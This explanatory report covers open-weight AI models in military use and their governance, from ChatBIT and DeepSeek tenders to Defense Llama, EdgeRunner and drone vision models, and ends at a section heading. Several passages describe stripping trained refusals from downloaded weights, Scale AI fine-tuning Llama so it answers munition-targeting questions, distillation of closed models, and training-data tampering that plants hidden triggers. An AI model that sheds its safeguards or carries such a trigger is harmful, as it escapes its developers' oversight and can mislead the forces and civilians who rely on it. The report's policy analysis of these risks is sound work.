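# Governance of military uses of open-weight AI models in international forums

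## What is an open-weight model, and what changes when armed forces use one?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has put the trained model itself (its "weights") online, where anyone, including armed forces, can download it, run it on their own machines and adapt it. Governments discuss the military use of AI in the expert group of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN General Assembly, a series of summits on responsible military AI, and the groups of states that coordinate export controls. Much of what a government might ask of an AI company, such as turning away a customer or reporting misuse, requires the company to control its product, and it has very little control once it has published the weights. This makes open-weight models a difficult case for anyone who wants international rules on military AI.

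### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of openness

A modern AI model is a long series of calculations. It turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into numbers and combines these with millions or billions of stored numbers to produce an output, such as the next word of an answer or a label for the object in the photograph. The stored numbers are called weights, or parameters, and they start out random. During training, a program compares the model's outputs with a vast number of examples and adjusts the weights a little each time, so the weights store whatever the model learns. Training a leading model takes a data centre full of specialised processors, and it produces a file containing the weights. Anyone who has that file and a fairly short program that describes how the numbers fit together can run the model without the data centre or the training data.

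They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to fit it to a particular task. An army might fine-tune a general model on its own doctrine or on years of logistics records. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, judged in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that fine-tuning typically takes far less skill and computing power than training a new model, and expected the difference to keep growing. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that in high-risk fields the specialised data are often harder to obtain than the model, so governments might do better to guard the data. That may work better against criminal groups than against armed forces, which already own much of the data they would need.

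"Open" covers a range of releases. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the term "open-source" for most of them, because many developers who call a release open withhold the training data or the full code. This is true of nearly all the better-known models. None of the sixteen notable releases compared in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, asks for. A Swiss public consortium went further with a national model, releasing the weights, data and training code together.

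The weights are enough to run or alter a model, but the other components, such as the training data, matter to anyone who wants to know what went into it. A defence ministry that adopts a foreign model with only the weights cannot reliably find out whether anyone tampered with the training data.

Some releases fall between open and closed. A developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages and watch for problems at each one. NTIA also points out that a model can be open at one stage and closed at the next, when someone builds a private product on a public base. An armed force does the same when it fine-tunes a downloaded model and classifies the result. People outside the force can then inspect only the original model, not the version in use.

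A model's licence sets out what users may do with it. Permissive licences allow almost anything. The NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement, for example, lets anyone use the company's models commercially and create and distribute derivatives. Other licences attach conditions. Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo, the model it published in December 2026. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German guide to the release, rates that licence as more generous than its name suggests but not open source. Some companies publish permissive and restricted versions within one model family, according to IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026), so a user's rights depend on which version they downloaded. The Open Source Initiative's criteria rule out discrimination against any field of endeavour, so a licence that forbids military use does not qualify as open source, even if the model's files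 circulate freely. It is also doubtful whether such a ban can restrain an army.

### What a supplier can still do after release

The user of a closed model normally sends requests to the developer's computers and gets answers back, while the weights stay on those computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what a developer gives up by publishing the weights instead. The following comparison draws on that list and NTIA's earlier account.

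| Step | Supplier of a closed model | Publisher of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a customer | Declines the contract or closes the account | Can set licence conditions, but anyone with a copy can run it |
| Watch use | Sees the requests that pass through its service and can filter them | Sees nothing that runs on other people's machines |
| Update | Changes the model, or its safeguards, for every user of the service | Can publish a new version, while old copies stay as they were |
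| Withdraw | Switches the model off | Can take down its own download page, while copies keep circulating |

A downloaded model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, but AISI notes that anyone who has the weights can often remove those refusals quite easily with further training.

In autumn 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI took a model from hosted access to open weights within two weeks. In October it made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its own service and promised on its Kimi blog to release the full weights by 4 November. Until the release, it could still close a user's account or change the model at any time. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) records that the weights were then posted on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, where anyone could download them and run the model independently. A publisher therefore has to take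 any steps to prevent misuse before it releases the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before the release.

The American developer Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyber exploits on its own, so that they could find and fix weaknesses first. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) analysed GLM-5.3, a model with strong abilities of the same kind that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released openly, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in the contrast. Still, the order of events shows that when one supplier withholds a model, it only delays wider access to such capabilities until somebody else publishes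 an equivalent.

Closed suppliers do not always have as much power as the table indicates. Users get round the safeguards of closed models too, as NTIA acknowledges, through prompting or the fine-tuning that some developers offer as a service. A supplier that installs its model on a military customer's classified network, with no outside connection, may see little of what the customer does there, and its power to update or withdraw the model depends on the contract and on physical access. It still has a known customer, a signed agreement and some prospect of future business, whereas the publisher of weights may never learn that an army is using them.

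Most of these properties appeal to armed forces. AISI lists among the benefits of open weights that no data go back to the developer and that no provider can alter or retire a model already in use. Amazon (2026) advertised Ergo to businesses on similar grounds, saying they could run it on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. A force that handles secrets, or fears that a foreign supplier might cut it off in a crisis, has stronger reasons than most businesses to want these things. The properties that attract a defence ministry are largely the ones that prevent the supplier from controlling the model, so restoring safeguards would take away part of what the ministry wanted.

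### How much hardware a model needs

Whether an armed force, or an armed group, can do without a supplier also depends on the size of the file. The sum is short:

storage in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 GB. Users can round each weight to 4 bits, which shrinks the model to about 35 GB but usually lowers its quality. The smaller version fits on a cheap memory stick. It also fits on one workstation graphics card with 48 GB, with room for the working memory it needs while running. Once downloaded, the model needs no internet connection, so it can run in a command post or aboard a ship with every radio off.

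The leading models are much bigger. KIberblick reports that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Using only some of the weights at a time makes a model faster and cheaper to run, but in the ordinary setup all of them must still be held in memory, which takes 550 GB at 4 bits per weight. Eight data-centre processors with 80 GB each would just about hold them. Amazon's download page tags the weights with both an 8-bit and a 4-bit format, so the total may be higher. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as "3T-class", which presumably means about three trillion parameters, or some 1.5 terabytes at 4 bits. Any sizeable defence ministry can afford such machines. A militia would have to use a less capable model, though perhaps not a much less capable one. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that the best model that fits on one server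 scored ten points below the top of a widely used capability index, and the best on a single graphics processor scored twenty-three points below.

The size of large models gives governments one way to restrict their use. Large models tend to run in commercial data centres, as NTIA observed, and takedown requests are more likely to work there than against a small model on a private laptop. Such requests are of little use against a state that owns its data centres.

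Much smaller models reached armed forces first. An object detector can only take an image and return boxes with labels such as "vehicle" or "person". Joseph Redmon and colleagues introduced YOLO, one of the best-known families of object detectors, in 2015 and released the code and weights for free. Its third version, from 2018, has about 62 million parameters. At 32 bits each, they take up about 250 MB, which is small enough for a computer that a drone can carry. The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in 2017 to detect objects in drone video automatically, and Google said the following year that it had supplied the project with open-source object-recognition software. In 2020, Redmon said he had stopped doing computer-vision research, partly because of its military applications.

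General-purpose language models raise different questions, because one model can translate, write code, summarise intelligence and draft plans, and its publisher cannot know which of these a user intends. Most of the recent policy debate is about these models. The definition of a "dual-use foundation model" that NTIA used requires at least tens of billions of parameters, hundreds of times more than YOLO has. A rule based on that definition would not cover the type of open model that militaries adopted first.

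### Who publishes the leading models, and how far they trail

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Mozilla counts seven of those eight as Chinese-built. Amazon's Ergo leads the American open-weight releases, but the best American models remain closed. The French company Mistral also publishes open-weight models.

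AISI's July estimate of the gap covers cyber capabilities. Its testers matched an open-weight model with the earlier closed model that scored about the same, then counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The testers also ran longer exercises, including a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that they think would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On these, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The two results give the headline figure of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI puts less weight on the longer exercises because it had few of them and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

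Newer cyber results do not show the gap closing further. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that the successor model, GLM-5.3, is where closed models were six to seven months earlier on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. AISI used a different measure, so the two figures do not show a trend. The Decoder reported that in a joint British and American government test, Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had earlier reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2. A lag of a few months can still mean a wide gap in ability, because closed models made one of their largest jumps in cyber skill in April 2026.

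The lag looks shorter on general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the best public closed model from 93 days earlier, and Ergo matched the best from 177 days earlier. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a stronger open model. Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months since January. All these figures compare public releases, and developers may have had equally strong models in private for some time.

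How far open-weight models appear to lag behind closed ones depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, put the lag at roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Amazon's own figures also vary by test. On a public coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, slightly above the 75.2 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On Amazon's unpublished set of very long tasks, Ergo scored highest among the open-weight models with 20.5, while Fable 5.2 scored 72.6.

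None of these tests measures military usefulness, and AISI warns against generalizing from cyber skills to anything else. A model a few months behind the best is probably good enough for translation or sorting reports, and a few months is short compared with the years armed forces often take to bring a new system into service. The gap should matter most in offensive cyber operations and in long tasks that a model carries out alone.

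### The law that already applies, and the forums that could add to it

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict whatever software a force uses. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions, and not launch an attack that they expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that this law covers all kinds of weapons, including future ones. A state therefore has the same duties when it uses a downloaded model. But these duties fall on the parties to a conflict and the people who fight in it. They do not cover whether a company may publish a model's weights, and any new rule on that would have to be agreed in some forum.

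A treaty body is a meeting of the states that have joined a particular treaty. The CCW, which dates from 1980, restricts or bans specific weapons through separate protocols, one of which outlaws blinding lasers. Its expert group on autonomous weapon systems works by consensus, so a single state can block a text by formally objecting. But a protocol that passes legally binds every state that ratifies it, and the major military powers have helped write it.

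In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote and none has a veto. Resolutions pass by majority, or by two-thirds on questions the Assembly treats as important. A resolution on military AI would be a recommendation and would not legally bind any state, even those that voted for it. However, the Assembly can start treaty negotiations, or adopt a treaty after negotiations elsewhere have failed to reach consensus. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days. The treaty binds only the states that have since joined it.

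Summits have looser rules. The host government invites whom it likes, often including companies and researchers, and circulates a declaration that each state may endorse or ignore. Examples include the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in 2023, 2024 and 2026, and the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, which covered AI more generally. Özcan and colleagues record that the Paris declaration drew 64 signatories, but not the United States or the United Kingdom. A reluctant state cannot block such a declaration, but it can abandon it without legal consequences. Summit declarations are at most political commitments, though later resolutions sometimes reuse their wording.

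An export-control regime is a group of supplier states that agree on lists of sensitive goods and technology and license their export under national law. The broadest for conventional arms and dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, which has 42 participating states. It is not a treaty, and its members decide by consensus. But its lists have more force than most declarations, because exporters who break the national laws that implement them can go to prison. Of all these forums, it comes closest to dealing with the movement of technology before any army has used it. Russia is a member, but China, where most of the leading publishers of open weights are based, is not.

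## How are armed forces and armed groups using open-weight models?

Most of the public evidence on military use of open-weight models comes from China and the United States, and much of it shows only interest. A research paper or patent is evidence that people connected with an armed force tried an idea or wanted to own it. A tender, a public request for bids, is slightly stronger evidence because it shows that a unit wants to buy something. A signed contract shows a purchase. Proof of use requires further evidence, such as a computer recovered from a weapon or a statement from an official or engineer who would know. Vendors also make such statements, but they are trying to sell the product.

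### ChatBIT and other Chinese work on Llama

The best-known case is ChatBIT, a Chinese research model for military intelligence work built on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight language models. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that it was developed by six researchers from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The team fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to answer questions on military subjects and help analysts process intelligence. At 16 bits per weight, a model of that size takes up 26 GB and runs on a single workstation card.

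Accounts of the paper differ on its date and base model. Pomfret and Pang date it to June 2024 and call the base model Llama 2. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, dates it to March and calls the base model Llama-13B, the name of a model from the first generation of Llama. Either way, the researchers used a small model that Meta released in 2023.

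The claim about ChatBIT's performance is weaker than it sounds. Pomfret and Pang reported that it beat some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, but noted that the researchers had not explained how they defined performance. Cheung's account shows that the team compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that American academics had made from the first Llama, and that the 90% figure described Vicuna. Even for Vicuna, the figure was overstated, because its developers had claimed 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, a weaker system than GPT-4, with GPT-4 acting as the judge.

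ChatBIT beat Vicuna on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and short phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Fine-tuning on military dialogue teaches a model the expected vocabulary, so it should score well whether or not its facts are right. The team's examples are a little more informative, including one in which ChatBIT described the US Army Research Laboratory accurately while Vicuna described it incorrectly. The researchers considered the model ready for military question-answering and operational support, and hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command decisions, but they did not report that any unit had adopted it.

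Meta, whose terms then prohibited military use, told Reuters that any PLA use was unauthorised. Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president of AI research, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is a bit unfair, since fine-tuning needs far less data than training from scratch, and Meta had an obvious reason to play the case down.

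Chinese weapons makers have tried Llama on harder tasks. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned maker of military aircraft, used Llama 2 to develop jamming tactics in a simulated air battle. The language model chose general settings for jamming an enemy radar, and smaller programs that learn by trial and error adjusted them from moment to moment. According to Cheung, the combination raised the simulation's reward score by about 25 to 31 percent. At an institute of Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, researchers explored using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to make computer-controlled forces in military simulations behave more realistically. A jamming tactic that scores well in a simulation may fail against a real radar, so the papers do not fully support Cheung's conclusion that such work is already improving China's defence capabilities.

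### DeepSeek and Qwen in Chinese procurement

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones on many tests, and the PLA no longer had to start from an American model. A Reuters investigation, which TechCentral carried that October, found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that referred to DeepSeek's models and one that referred to Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools. It acknowledges that military AI notices are relatively few on a platform that posts around 25,000 a day.

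Units of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) have sought DeepSeek models for very different uses. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of PLA procurement documents that McFaul, Bresnick and their colleagues analysed at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range (a closed network for practising attack and defence) that worked with DeepSeek and included "intelligent attack" among its functions. In August, another unit asked for a DeepSeek system that could translate, extract key information, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other units wanted DeepSeek in a command system for groups of uncrewed vehicles, and in tools for propaganda and "psychological attack".

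It can be hard to tell whose model an army is using. In a May 2025 tender, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen NVIDIA H100 processors, which fall under American export controls, for research on modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. The laboratory may have meant the only 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had published, which was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained further on answers from DeepSeek's R1.

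McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying" open-weight models, but tenders cannot show that a supplier delivered or that the system worked. They concede that their documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption. They also argue for tighter controls on chips, and that case is easier to make if the PLA is adopting the models quickly.

Cheung and Lau report that private firms have won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools for the PLA, ahead of state-owned companies. Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer maker that builds mainly on Huawei's chips, won one of the biggest contracts. All the defence contracts they describe for the firm, worth tens of millions of renminbi, are for AI hardware. An army that uses an open-weight model has to buy the machines, and perhaps help setting them up, but it does not have to buy the model. A unit with spare processors and a competent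 engineer could start using DeepSeek without any contract, so procurement records probably undercount use.

Chinese companies and universities have made more striking claims. In February 2025 Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 km/h. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. At about five milliseconds per scenario, a language model would need many processors working in parallel to write even a sentence about each one, so conventional simulation software may have done much of the assessment. Beihang University filed a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small, slow aircraft. Reuters could not verify the Xi'an claim or establish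 whether all the products it reviewed existed.

In the clearest Chinese statement of use, a senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang aircraft design institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. A US State Department spokesman made a much broader allegation to Reuters, that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations. Reuters published no details to support the allegation. Because DeepSeek's model weights are open, the PLA can use them without the company's help.

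Recorded Future (2025), an American security company, judged that the PLA "very likely" uses models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others, for intelligence work. This is an inference based partly on patent applications. In one application, a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military language model on a combination of intercepted signals, reports from human sources and satellite data.

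Closed models have also contributed to Chinese military AI. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In this technique, called distillation, a researcher puts many questions to a strong model and trains a smaller model to imitate its answers. The researcher then holds the smaller model's weights and can run it without the American supplier, even though the supplier never published its own model's weights.

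### Defense Llama and its targeting advice

In November 2024, the American defence contractor Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. Meta said the same day that it was opening Llama to US defence agencies. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) lists planning military operations and understanding adversaries' vulnerabilities among the model's purposes, and limits its use to controlled government systems.

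Scale AI fine-tuned Defense Llama mainly because ordinary models kept refusing military questions. Dan Tadross, who ran Scale's federal business, told a reporter that an officer who got the reply "You should seek a diplomatic solution" during an exercise would slam the laptop shut. His team trained the model on examples of the answers it wanted, then adjusted the tone using human feedback and the intelligence agencies' style guides. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) describes a demonstration in which a commercial model declined to say which munition would destroy a hardened structure near a civilian facility, while Defense Llama answered at length. Tadross said that some users in combatant commands (the headquarters that run American military operations) already had access, but he would not name the units or the networks.

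Scale drew criticism for a similar example on its website, in which a user asked which guided bombs an F-35B could use on a reinforced concrete building "while minimizing collateral damage". The model suggested three, weighing from 500 to 2,000 pounds. The Intercept (2024) showed the exchange to munitions and targeting specialists, who thought it was nearly useless. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb-disposal technician, pointed out that asking for that type of bomb already excluded the munitions that forces generally use to limit collateral damage. He also found factual errors, including a 500-pound penetrating bomb that does not exist in the American arsenal. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who runs an arms research firm, thought that non-specialists would be in most danger because they would be least likely to notice the mistakes. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht, objected that using the tool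 this way seemed to bypass the legal duties of military planners.

Scale replied that the picture was a hypothetical example for a website and did not represent the deployed model, and it added the caption "for demo purposes only". That is a fair point, since the critics never tested Defense Llama itself, but it is still odd to advertise a targeting tool with an answer that a bomb technician could fault. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, was sure that no American targeting cell used a language model in this way. Scale did not say whether any customer did.

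### Other American and European uses

Much of the work companies have described is more mundane. According to a Meta statement that Fortune (2024) quoted, Oracle was adapting Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents for technicians, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data.

The American company EdgeRunner AI has published the most detailed technical account of adapting an open-weight model for military use. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records made from military documents. One language model summarised the documents, a second turned them into questions and answers, and a third passed, corrected or discarded each pair. The model needs about 10 GB at 4 bits per weight, so it can run on a good laptop with no network connection.

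FitzGerald and colleagues describe the result as parity with GPT-5, at the time one of the best closed models. They made twelve comparisons between the two, using four sets of military questions at three settings of reasoning effort. EdgeRunner 20B won three, lost two and tied seven, but a tie means only that the test could not separate the models. At the medium setting, the ties included questions for combat medics, where EdgeRunner 20B made 32% more errors than GPT-5, and questions on cyber operations, where it made 39% more. Three of the four test sets also came from an adapted version of the process that produced the training data, which probably favours the fine-tuned model, though officers checked the sets afterwards. The safest reading is probably that fine-tuning can bring a laptop-sized model near a leading one on questions about written doctrine. The results do not show that the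 model can plan an operation, or that soldiers are using it. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) refers to significant interest among the armed forces and contractors.

The US government made open models part of its purchasing in May 2026, when the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the suppliers included open-source ones and called this "a new effort" for the department. TechSpot identifies the open-source suppliers as NVIDIA, whose agreement centres on its open Nemotron models, and the start-up Reflection AI. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether all eight companies had clearance to run their models on those networks, and Breaking Defense (2026) found no date for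 when the models would be available. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, a vendor announcement, says that Palantir, a defence software company, is bringing Nemotron to government systems with no outside connection.

Most publicly known American military use still involves closed models. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI portal, had had more than 1.3 million users by May 2026. It offered Google's Gemini, and Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that the portal added OpenAI's ChatGPT in August. The most serious reported combat use also involves a closed model. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, to help with targeting in the war in Iran.

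There is less evidence that European forces use open-weight models. The French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026, covering models, software and services that run on French-controlled infrastructure. Helsing, a German maker of military AI and drones, announced a partnership with Mistral a year earlier. Mistral releases the weights of only some of its models, so neither announcement shows that a European force uses open ones. A customer that runs a closed model on its own servers gets much of the independence that open weights offer, and France may care more about the supplier's nationality than the licence.

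### Drones with open vision models

Object detectors are probably the open-weight models used most directly in combat. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot in the last few hundred metres of the flight, so developers on both sides have put small computers on drones. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers the drone towards it after the link is lost. More autonomous versions also look for targets themselves.

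An open object-detection model such as YOLO saves a developer most of the training. Its standard public version recognises 80 kinds of everyday object, including people, cars and trucks but not tanks. Its early layers have already learned to pick out edges, shapes and textures, so a developer can fine-tune it on a few thousand labelled frames of drone footage. Kateryna Bondar, who studied Ukraine's military AI for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in 2025, described Ukrainian developers who retrain publicly available models on battlefield data and keep them small enough to run on cheap chips.

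Some of the evidence on Russian use comes from wreckage. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence published an analysis of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets on its own. The drone carried a Chinese-made computer with an NVIDIA Jetson Orin processor, which is good evidence that it had AI on board. But such a processor can run almost any small detector, so analysts cannot tell from the hardware alone whether the software started as an open or a proprietary model. Some drones may not need a trained detector at all, because older tracking methods can follow a patch of pixels that the pilot has marked.

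Reuters also found about two dozen Chinese tenders and patents for drones meant to recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help. Reuters did not report that any of them specified open vision models.

### Armed groups

No documented case comparable to ChatBIT or Defense Llama involves a non-State armed group. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) mentions that analysts in Southeast Asia worry about such groups but gives no examples. Researchers have seen supporters of terrorist groups use generative AI for propaganda. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with online platforms, said in 2023 that it had archived more than 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorist and extremist channels. It is rarely possible to tell which model made an image or a translated leaflet, and ordinary consumer services can produce both.

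The lack of known cases is weak evidence that armed groups are not using open-weight models. Most of the evidence of Chinese use comes from patents and tenders, which armed groups do not file or post. A group that already builds attack drones could add an object detector for the price of a small computer, and outsiders would probably learn of it only if they recovered one of the drones.

### The cases by strength of evidence

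| Evidence | Case and date | Model | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest: paper or patent | ChatBIT, intelligence questions, 2024 | Llama, 13 billion parameters | Adoption by any unit |
| | AVIC, radar jamming in simulation, 2024 | Llama 2 | Performance against real radar |
| | Norinco institute, simulated forces, 2024 | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Use in PLA training |
| | Beihang University, decisions for drone swarms, 2025 | DeepSeek | A working system |
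| | EdgeRunner 20B, offline assistant, 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | Use by soldiers |
| Intent to buy: tender | PLA units, translation, cyber range and vehicle control, 2025 | DeepSeek | Delivery and performance |
| | PLA laboratory, electromagnetic and infrared modelling, 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Whether it obtained the processors |
| Purchase: contract or agreement | Private Chinese firms, tools for the PLA, 2025 | DeepSeek | What the tools do in service |
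| | Pentagon with NVIDIA and Reflection AI, classified networks, 2026 | Nemotron and others | Start date and extent of use |
| | French armed forces ministry, 2026 | Mistral | Whether the models are open or closed |
| Use: statement by a user, vendor or researcher | Defense Llama, US commands, 2024 | Llama 3 | Which units, and for what |
| | AVIC's Shenyang institute, aircraft research, 2025 | DeepSeek | Any use beyond the design office |
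| | Ukrainian drone developers, target recognition, 2025 | Publicly available vision models | Which models, in which drones |
| Use: recovered hardware | Russian V2U drone, target selection, 2025 | Unknown | Whether the model is open |

Norinco showed the P60 vehicle as a product, so it is further along than a research paper, but nobody has documented a sale or a unit that operates it.

### Why armed forces choose open weights

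Researchers on both sides of the Pacific point to the ability of open-weight models to work offline. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that commercial AI depends on a working data centre and a network to reach it, either of which an enemy can destroy. Even in peacetime, security rules keep classified material off public networks. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology make nearly the same argument about electronic jamming, which can cut off a drone or a forward command post just when it needs the model.

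Armed forces also want models that don't refuse their requests. Scale could train away Llama's refusals because it had the weights. The supplier of a closed model might have done the same for a military customer, but the customer would have had to ask, and the supplier could have attached conditions.

In early 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute of this kind with Anthropic over whether and how the military was using Claude in certain operations. It moved to blacklist the company as a "supply chain risk", a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. Afterwards Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and gave this as the reason for signing up several suppliers, open and closed. A ministry with an open model on its own servers as a tolerable substitute can bargain harder with closed suppliers, even if hardly anyone uses the open model.

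The PLA regards foreign countries as unreliable suppliers. Chinese writers describe DeepSeek as a step towards "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on Western technology, and value its ability to run on Huawei's processors. They also expect it to be cheap. Cheung and Lau describe one military study that reports that DeepSeek used about 40 percent less energy in training than GPT-4-class systems, and another that puts its size at an eighth of GPT-4's. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training energy or size, so both comparisons rely on guesses.

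### What holds them back

The PLA's own specialists worry about reliability. Cheung and Lau cite Chinese evaluations in which a DeepSeek model sometimes gave unstable tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other evaluators found that response times varied, that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and that the tests were too small to support firm conclusions. These problems are not unique to open models, but a force that adapts a model itself also has to test it, and if it simply downloaded the model, it may have no supplier under contract to fix the faults it finds.

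Size is a second obstacle. A paper from a PLA artillery academy describes DeepSeek's R1 as too big for small autonomous vehicles and recommends the "more compact" V3, but DeepSeek published both at the same size, 671 billion parameters, or about 335 GB at 4 bits per weight. The advice makes sense only if it refers to one of the smaller derivatives. Claims that DeepSeek suits drones need the same correction. A drone could carry a smaller, less capable model trained on R1's outputs, or it could send queries to a bigger computer elsewhere and again depend on a radio link.

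Some Chinese analysts also fear tampering. Someone who alters a model's training can make it give wrong answers only when it encounters a particular phrase or image. A buyer could test such a model for months without finding the trigger. The analysts propose verification by several parties, watermarks that make copies traceable, and stricter access controls. Jensen Huang, chief executive of NVIDIA, which sells the processors that open models run on, argues instead that "safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source", because customers can inspect and modify what they run. Customers can run any test they like, but nobody can yet read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code, so inspection offers less reassurance than it does with ordinary software.

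### What public sources cannot settle

The public evidence is a poor guide to who uses open-weight models most, because it depends heavily on who publishes. Chinese researchers write papers and the PLA posts some of its tenders online, and analysts in Washington have the funding and the motive to read them. American companies also advertise their work. Much less is known about forces that buy without publicity or attract fewer foreign analysts, but there is no good reason to think they use open models less. Secrecy also hides the most sensitive uses everywhere, so the known cases probably lean towards office work and early research.

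Even when a system is well documented, its base model may not be identifiable. A contractor can fine-tune an open model, rename it and sell it as its own. In a tender, "DeepSeek" may refer to the full R1 or a small derivative, or it may be used only because the name is fashionable. The sources also don't show how much the models matter, and nobody outside the forces concerned can say whether an open-weight model changed a targeting decision or how often an officer overruled one.

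Recovered equipment could reveal some of the open-weight models that armed forces and armed groups use. Fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's weights close to their original values, so an examiner who extracted the weights from a captured drone could compare them with published models and often identify the original. But the armed forces that collect such wreckage have good reasons not to publish their findings.

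## Do the general AI governance processes concentrate on closed frontier systems?

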